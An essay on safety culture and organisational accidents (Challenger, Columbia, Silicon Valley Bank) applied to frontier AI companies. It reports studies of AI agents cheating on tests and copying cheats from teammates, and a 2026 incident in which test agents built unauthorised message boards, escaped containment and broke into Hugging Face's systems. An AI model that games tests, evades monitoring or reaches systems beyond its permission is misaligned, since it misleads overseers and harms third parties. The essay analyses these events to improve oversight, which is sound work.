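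Nobody can rerun the Moerdijk restart with the same operators in a better organisation. Researchers can run a similar experiment with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with software tools. They can put copies of the same model to work in different arrangements and compare the results. The results are also relevant to frontier AI companies because agents now do much of the work there.

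*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both.

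With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did discover it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

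Giving the team a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's files, worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the others. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead combined with a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve. The statement seems to have worked differently from the lead, because it made agents' individual decisions more cautious but did not make them test more.

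The result varied by task. When the models built a news recommender that was meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. All the models tested were Anthropic's. Because the two goals were incompatible, a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between lives and money, although a missed case of sepsis was fatal according to the instructions.

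Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code to fit the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Among agents running on a small OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents access to a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

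Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid controlled only where the cheating started, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one with accepted cheats. The amount of cheating also depended on the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

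These experiments are unusually direct evidence that individuals' behaviour depends on the organisation around them, because the individuals were identical. For human organisations, they show at most that such effects are possible, not how large they would be. Unlike employees, agents have no careers to protect. They may resemble human bystanders because they learned from human writing, or stay within their assigned tasks because their developers trained them to.

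An agent's habit of cheating also seems to mostly end with the conversation, while a person who learns to cut corners keeps the habit. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A company that relies on agents to write its code can still use these findings without knowing whether people behave the same way.

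### When everyone is responsible

If safety is treated as a property of the organisation, it may end up being nobody's responsibility. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems answerable for it. An executive can announce that "the system failed" and carry on as before. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers already escape responsibility this way, because their systems are complicated and their organisations treat failures as inevitable.

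Explaining an accident through the organisation can excuse the people involved, but it doesn't have to. In Leveson's scheme, every controller, including each manager, has a responsibility, the authority to fulfil it and a way to be held to account. Leveson lists the diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion. This was a fault in the organisation, and the remedy was to make specific people responsible for specific tasks.

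Srinivasan and colleagues tested something close to this objection by telling every programmer agent in one version of the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not close the gap with single agents. Appointing a single lead, which could also change other agents' work, often did. A human safety lead who can't delay a launch would mainly serve as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

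### Individuals still differ

Differences in people's skill or honesty can decide how an accident ends. At Three Mile Island, more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not understood what was happening. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* credits engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with fighting for safer weapons against an organisational tendency to cover up failures.

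The agents also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is good evidence that an individual can resist a bad norm. Character may matter more with agents than with people, because a company that chooses one model gets thousands of workers with the same weaknesses. But good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

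The organisation affects how much good its members' honesty achieves, though it does not fully determine what they do. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, 20% of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning still cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

### Whether any organisation is good enough

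Perrow agrees that the organisation matters more than the operator. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). But he argues that for some technologies, no organisation will be good enough.

These technologies combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily follow. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the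 failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow thinks such systems also make impossible demands on management, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem. He wants society to abandon or scale back the most dangerous of these systems, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

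The high-reliability researchers were more optimistic. The political scientist Scott Sagan summarised their view as the belief that well-designed organisations can compensate for human frailties and be considerably more rational than individuals. His book *The limits of safety* then tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, a hard case for Perrow's theory because no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found records of lost bombers that had flown into the Russian warning net and officers who had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. He also found that crashes of B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons had disappeared from the official histories.

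A conference abstract of this work, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be fully safe. Adding safety devices often creates hidden weaknesses that several devices share. Tight coupling lets one failure set off others. People's own interests limit what the organisation learns from accidents. An AI company could introduce a shared weakness by using one copy of a model to check another's work, although Vaid's reviewer caught almost every cheat by agents running on the same model it ran on.

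According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues think the near misses could support either side, since they may show how lucky everyone was or how well the defences worked. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says that several accidents nearly caused nuclear explosions and that at least some of the safety systems worked. Sagan's evidence is more damaging to the claim that these organisations learned from their mistakes, because the official history leaves out a crash, which makes it hard to learn from.

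Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories. Perrow's theory would predict many accidents in aviation and relatively few in mining, but aviation has a very good safety record and mining a bad one. Perrow also treats all the designs in an industry as equally complex and tightly coupled. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with unusual advantages. These organisations understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and often existed mainly to keep people safe. The aircraft carriers in the studies were operating in peacetime and could cancel flights in bad weather. A frontier AI company understands its technology poorly, changes it constantly and has to sell it, so it can't expect the same habits to make it as safe.

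Perrow's pessimism may not carry over to AI companies either, because engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. An AI company can also gain time by releasing a model to a few customers first and keeping the old one ready. Vaid similarly suggests that a system for teams of agents should label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a cheat marked as accepted and copy it.

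## How organisations come to ignore warnings

Organisations that ignore a warning have often discussed it first and found a respectable reason to carry on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one way this happens the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a standard because it has not yet caused harm. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is a study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

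### How damage became acceptable

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, came to accept that it did, in roughly five steps:

1. An anomaly appears. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings.
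2. Someone finds a local explanation. Engineers blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the ring. They also tested damaged rings and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal.
3. Further launches do no harm. More rings came back damaged, but every shuttle came back too, so the decision to keep flying acquired a record of success.
4. The standard widens. "No damage" became "no more damage than the tests allow". In 1985, after gas burned right through one ring and damaged its backup, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launching, then waived it before each flight.
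5. The burden of proof reverses. Launching no longer needs a special argument, but waiting does.

Each step looked reasonable to people who had accepted the one before. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought the reasoning was wrong from the second step. *Reflections on safety* recounts that NASA treated the undamaged part of a ring as a safety factor. But a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and these rings were not working as designed. Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

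### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried that cold, stiff rubber would not seal the joints in time. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), had produced a bad leak past one of the rings. On a conference call with 34 participants, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

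Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, found the argument weak. Thiokol's charts showed that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F (24°C), and the company had never proposed a limit of 53°F before. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said that the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

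Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting but gave up when they saw nobody was listening. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch, without asking the engineers to vote. Back on the call, Thiokol said the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

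Boisjoly later told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was not. Lund said that they had tried to prove the booster would fail and couldn't. They could hardly have done so, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. With the usual rule reversed, their ignorance counted in favour of launching instead of being a reason to wait.

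Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules, although she had begun her research expecting to find that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. NASA's reviews required quantitative support for every recommendation, and Mulloy thought he was applying the usual standard to an unusually weak argument. In her view, schedule pressure had its effect earlier, by shaping what everyone regarded as normal. *Reflections on safety* puts more of the blame on managers who wanted to keep launching quickly to justify the cost of the shuttle.

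If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have made NASA's next launch safer, because their replacements would have read the same documents and found the same reasons to launch. Replacing them could have helped if they had been gambling.

Thiokol's engineers also made a simpler mistake by charting only the flights with damaged rings. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all of the coldest launches had damage and most of the warm ones did not. The engineers already had the figures to draw this fuller chart, which might have satisfied even Mulloy.

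### Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joints and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing another seven people.

NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had fallen off on most flights. Because the shuttles had always returned, managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam had hit one of the boosters, and NASA had kept flying while it looked into the cause.

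While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers wanted to know who needed them and why, and the pictures were never taken. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but to get them they first had to show that it might be. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose staff included Vaughan, recognised the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986.

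The reforms had fixed the joint but not the way NASA handled anomalies. The board found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding, so they were poorly placed to obstruct it. NASA had also flown 87 successful missions since *Challenger*, which made the foam look harmless. If the true risk was about 1 in 100 per flight, as Feynman's engineers thought, that many successes were not much evidence of safety.

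### A bank that changed its model

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which would lose value if interest rates rose. Its board set a limit on how much the bank could lose from a change in rates, as estimated by the bank's own model. From 2017 onwards, the model repeatedly showed that the bank was over the limit.

In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed its interest-rate risk model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This made the risk appear smaller, although the bank still owned the same bonds. Interest rates rose, and in March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, published in April 2023, called the change to the model poorly supported.

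Unlike NASA, which had loosened its standard, the bank kept its limit and changed how it measured its risk. Its case fits Vaughan's concept less well than the shuttle cases do, because the bank may have preferred the income from its bonds to a safer balance sheet. The Federal Reserve also admitted that its own supervisors had seen problems and been slow to act.

An AI company could make a similar change by revising how it scores a test of dangerous capabilities just after a model has crossed the threshold. The new scoring might be better, but the company would have more reason to believe this if someone with no stake in the launch had approved it.

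### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes the warnings its staff received and how they responded.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
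| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service had an administrator-level compromise | They took the service offline, made partial fixes and brought up a rebuilt version |
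| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led investigators to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The main intrusion took place between 10 and 13 July, after OpenAI had resumed the tests. By then, at least two groups of staff had seen agents using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident were not aware of the board or its significance. This is an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, where an organisation's divisions and reporting lines can hide information from the people who need it, even if nobody intends to. The NASA officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch without hearing about the conference call were in a similar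 position.

It is harder to explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have done so because they were used to models cheating. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that affects all the most advanced language models, and most of the cheats it sees are simple shortcuts. Someone who sees such shortcuts every week might mistake a message board for another one. This is a guess, and the staff may have had a better reason, such as confidence that other safeguards would hold.

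Two employees had raised a broader concern months earlier. They emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* article whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the article, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper had seen messages.

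OpenAI's own findings give the concern some support. The company already used software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### An investigation of the agents

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the agents in detail but contains little about the company. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, none of which concerned what its staff had decided or why. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of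 OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

OpenAI chose the dates to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. It could also redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and thought every important redaction had been mentioned. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

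Several staff researchers told METR that the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. But they said this after the break-in, so it isn't clear how many of them knew in May or thought it mattered.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. With that access, investigators could have asked the on-call staff what they were thinking on 27 June.

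### What OpenAI changed

The most important organisational change is to the burden of proof. When the monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff traced the alert to real misbehaviour and still let the test run. If OpenAI had classed that alert as one of the most severe, they would have been expected to pause the test under the new rule.

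OpenAI is also writing rules about what behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It now requires that the reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The company paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

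Other changes may make warnings less likely to reach senior leaders. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team days after disclosing the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for the change, that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on". Putting risk analysts next to the engineers may help them notice more problems, but in May a team noticed a problem and the warning didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

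In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If their former colleagues believe them, fewer people may report the next message board, even if the escalation rules require it.

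### Agents or managers?

OpenAI's explanation focuses on the agents. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. For 198 of the 898 test tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. This is broadly consistent with Vaid's finding that agents cheat more after seeing a cheat accepted.

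OpenAI accepts some organisational blame. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes.

*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the technical report as too narrow. It argues that OpenAI treats a deep problem as an ordinary one, to be solved with better security and monitoring. It also objects that the report includes none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This is a serious omission for the study of safety culture, because the report describes in detail what the agents did but not why a member of staff thought the test could continue.

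Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to discussing the agents' motives at all. They count 64 days from the first sighting until OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model, and describe the incident as a series of ordinary management failures. OpenAI's decision-makers set the agents' goals, loosened the restrictions on some of the tests and resumed work after a compromise. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

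Nguyen and colleagues are right that calling an agent "rogue" can make a decision to restart a test sound like bad luck. But they go too far in saying that the outputs were simply the result of human decisions. Some agents found the message board, recognised that the others were hacking, and refused to join in. Nobody at OpenAI had decided which agents would refuse, and the company needs to understand why only some did if it is to prevent another incident. The danger arose from the agents' behaviour and lasted until July because of the staff's decisions.

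### When "bad culture" explains an accident

All these accounts come from people who knew the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war and judge how likely its possible outcomes had been. People told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told. This hindsight bias also affects judgements of blame. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had occurred thought the city negligent for not paying.

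Hindsight also makes warnings look bigger than they were. In their entry for 27 June, Nguyen and colleagues say that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. METR counted those messages and files on a different board, which agents set up on 8 July after the rebuild had wiped the old one, so the on-call staff could not have ignored them in June.

Kroll and colleagues write that the risks behind disasters such as *Challenger* were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. But NASA's engineers also knew of hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and most of those parts never caused a disaster. As with the shortfalls INPO found at nuclear plants, a fair judgement of how an organisation handles warnings has to include the warnings that no accident followed.

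"Bad culture" can also be a circular explanation, if an investigator infers it from an accident and then uses it to explain the same accident. It becomes informative when the evidence for the culture is independent of the accident. Vaughan's account largely meets this test, because she relied on reviews and waivers that NASA had written before the accident. These documents show NASA's standard shifting, and an auditor could have found the same thing in 1985. Researchers can also test the concept at organisations that have had no accident, by checking whether their limits drift towards whatever has recently happened without harm.

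The third step of normalisation requires people to treat a lucky escape as a success, and experiments provide some further evidence that they do. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to assess a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped disaster by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed.

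OpenAI's case is less clear. Normalisation might explain the decision of 27 June, but an investigator would need evidence that the company used to stop tests because of this kind of behaviour and gradually stopped doing so. Poor communication explains the restart on 7 July better than normalisation does, because leaders can't have grown used to a message board they hadn't heard of. If the *New York Times* account is right, some executives also knew that the monitoring was weak and put the schedule first. Vaughan looked for this kind of deliberate gamble at NASA and did not find it.

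These explanations require different remedies, and calling them all "bad culture" would hide the differences between them. The 30-minute rule addresses normalisation, and the escalation rules address poor communication. Neither would do much about an executive who hears a warning and decides that the release date matters more.

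## What a questioning attitude is

The public record does not show what OpenAI's on-call staff checked on 27 June before they advised that the test could go on. It is therefore unclear whether they showed what the nuclear industry calls a questioning attitude, one of the nine traits on the NRC's list.

### The nuclear industry's definition

The NRC defines a questioning attitude as one in which individuals avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions and activities, so as to find discrepancies that might lead to an error. INPO adds assumptions and anomalies to the things they should challenge. The NRC's *Safety Culture Trait Talk*, a leaflet from 2014, describes what this looks like at work:

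- **Challenging assumptions.** Staff ask for the basis of any decision that seems to reduce safety, and offer an opposing view when they think something is wrong.
- **Looking into anomalies.** When a reading is abnormal, staff investigate it before they blame the gauge.
- **Stopping when unsure.** If nobody can carry out a procedure as written, work stops until somebody has resolved the problem.
- **Resisting complacency.** Staff inspect the site every time, however often the job has gone well, and plan for mistakes even while they expect to succeed.

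Behind all four is a belief that complex technologies can fail in ways nobody predicted.

The leaflet illustrates the attitude with an invented accident. A hospital has just upgraded the software of a machine that treats cancer with a radioactive source. A medical physicist tries to transfer a patient's treatment plan to the machine and gets an error message. After several failed attempts, he types the plan in by hand without finding out what caused the error. A bug in the upgrade changes one of the settings, and the machine irradiates tissue outside the treatment area and gives the treatment site too little radiation. The NRC concludes that a questioning attitude would have let him catch the fault, but the hospital had also skipped the independent review that its own procedure required.

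The NRC's examples suggest a narrower reading of the definition, in which certain events call for a question, such as a surprising result, an instruction that doesn't fit the situation or the start of a new task. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to follow, because somebody who continually challenged every condition would never finish a job. Sedaoui (2016), in *A questioning attitude*, adds that people should also question their own condition. For example, an engineer who has barely slept before a launch review should ask whether she is fit to judge the results, and may need to take more time, get help or let somebody else judge them.

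An earlier version of the industry's principles, on the NRC's website, traces accidents to decisions that reflect flaws in the organisation's shared assumptions, so people need to question those assumptions too. This is much harder than questioning a test score. For example, it is hard to question the belief that low scores always come from bugs in the test software when everyone on the team holds it and it has been right twenty times.

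### Scepticism, contrarianism and thinking like an attacker

An engineer with a questioning attitude wants to resolve a doubt because it is holding up the work, whereas a general sceptic doubts all sorts of claims and can leave them unresolved for years. Someone who is very sceptical of a safety test but launches the model anyway lacks a questioning attitude.

Contrarians oppose a view because other people hold it. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* contrasts naysayers with constructive challengers, who try to help a group develop several strong options. A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask what evidence would change their minds. The engineer who questions an odd score should be able to name a check that would satisfy her, and should agree to the launch if the model passes it.

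The security mindset is closer to a questioning attitude. According to the security expert Bruce Schneier, most engineers think about how to make things work, while people with this mindset think about how to make them fail. In *The Security Mindset*, he gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first idea was that he could claim somebody else's valuables by painting it on them and calling the police.

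*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends both a questioning attitude and a security mindset to AI developers, and describes the security mindset as going further because it takes an attacker's view and considers the worst case. But a security mindset would not replace a questioning attitude. When a model's refusal rate falls from 98% to 91%, a questioning engineer asks why. A security-minded colleague asks how a determined user could get dangerous instructions out of a model that refuses 98% of the time. The colleague doesn't need an anomaly to start asking questions, but might never discover that the software counting the refusals is broken.

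Both habits treat harmless-looking oddities as worth investigating. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses a company that could be induced to send live ants to an unsuspecting stranger. Someone with a security mindset wants to know what else the company would send, while most people see no reason to care.

### Effective challenge in banks

Bank supervisors have a related concept, "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". The models are statistical ones, such as Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model. Effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

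American regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the concept and calls for challengers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. However, the new guidance is not binding, and it does not cover generative AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement from the OCC, which regulates national banks, attributes the exclusion to the technology being new and changing quickly.

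The US standards body NIST had fewer reservations about applying the idea to AI. In its suggestions for applying the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising, NIST describes effective challenge as a "culture-based practice" in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. Partly to guard against groupthink, it recommends audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

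Everyone in an organisation, including the newest employee, is supposed to have a questioning attitude, while effective challenge requires expertise and power. A company needs both, because the person who notices an odd result often can't do much about it.

Anthropic's process for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, resembles effective challenge. According to the model's system card, where Anthropic publishes test results, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised in writing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then received both documents and made the decision. The reviewers probably had the expertise that the Federal Reserve asks for, but their influence depended on how willing those two people were to change their minds.

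### Why an appointed critic may not help

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood. Many companies now ask a team member to play the same role. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that an assigned devil's advocate was a poor substitute for a colleague who really disagreed.

Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which she began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low amount. Each participant then read arguments that seemed to come from the other members but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, all the others agreed with the participant. In others, one member argued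 for a high amount, and the same arguments were presented either as a sincere opinion or as those of a devil's advocate chosen by the experimenter.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise had made them more one-sided.

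Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position made no significant difference, even though she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to play the part.

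Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, since they can't persuade a role-player to change position. But the "sincere" dissenter in the second experiment was also acting. She was the researchers' accomplice and typed from a script, so the result depended on whether the others believed she meant it. If a company gives a real dissenter an official title, colleagues could stop believing that the dissenter is sincere.

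The experiments measured thoughts and solutions, and nobody in them was looking for a hidden fault. Appointed critics may also differ in usefulness. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which somebody also argues for a counterproposal. This doesn't contradict Nemeth's result, because the study compared two kinds of assigned dissent and didn't test sincere dissent.

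Rotating the role of critic among the members of an AI company's launch committee is unlikely to make the committee think harder. The company would do better to find someone who already has doubts and ask that person to present them. If nobody inside has any, it can invite an outsider who does. The Church did this after abolishing the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects he improved the scrutiny.

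Sincere dissent can still fail, as Boisjoly's did on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. Kroll and colleagues, who apply Nemeth's work to AI, point out that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may only create the appearance of scrutiny.

People assigned to criticise are more useful when they can produce evidence as well as arguments. Nemeth is doubtful about red teams because their members are also playing a role, but if a red team gets a model to explain how to make a poison, it hardly matters whether the testers sincerely believed the model was unsafe.

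### How much doubt is enough

How unsure someone should be before stopping a launch depends on what stopping would cost and what a fault would cost. Suppose that a two-day stop costs an AI company $4 million, that launching with a serious fault costs it $1 billion, and that two days are enough to find and fix any such fault. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the probability of a serious fault is *p*, launching without a check costs the company *p* × $1 billion on average, while stopping always costs $4 million. The company therefore gains from stopping whenever *p* is greater than 4 million ÷ 1 billion, or 0.4%.

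The employee who has the doubt faces different stakes. Suppose she gains 1 unit of standing at work if she speaks up and is right, and loses 4 if she speaks up and is wrong. If *p* is the probability that she is right, her expected gain from speaking up is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

If she thinks the chance of a fault is between 0.4% and 80%, speaking up is good for the company but bad for her. At 5%, a stop would on average save the company $46 million and leave her 3.75 units worse off.

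Hiring braver people would not close this gap. An employee who lost only 1 unit by being wrong would still keep quiet unless she was at least 50% sure she was right, and one who lost a tenth of a unit would keep quiet below about 9%. The penalty would have to fall to almost nothing, about 0.004 units, to bring her threshold down to the company's. The company could instead leave the penalty at 4 units and raise the reward to 996, but then staff would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their doubts. Removing the penalty is more sensible, and only the people who control pay, promotion and praise can do it, so a company can't leave the questioning attitude to individuals.

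Real employees care about more than their standing, and an engineer who dreads a poisoning may well speak up when there is a 5% chance of one. But a company that relies on this expects its most conscientious staff to harm their own careers to keep it safe.

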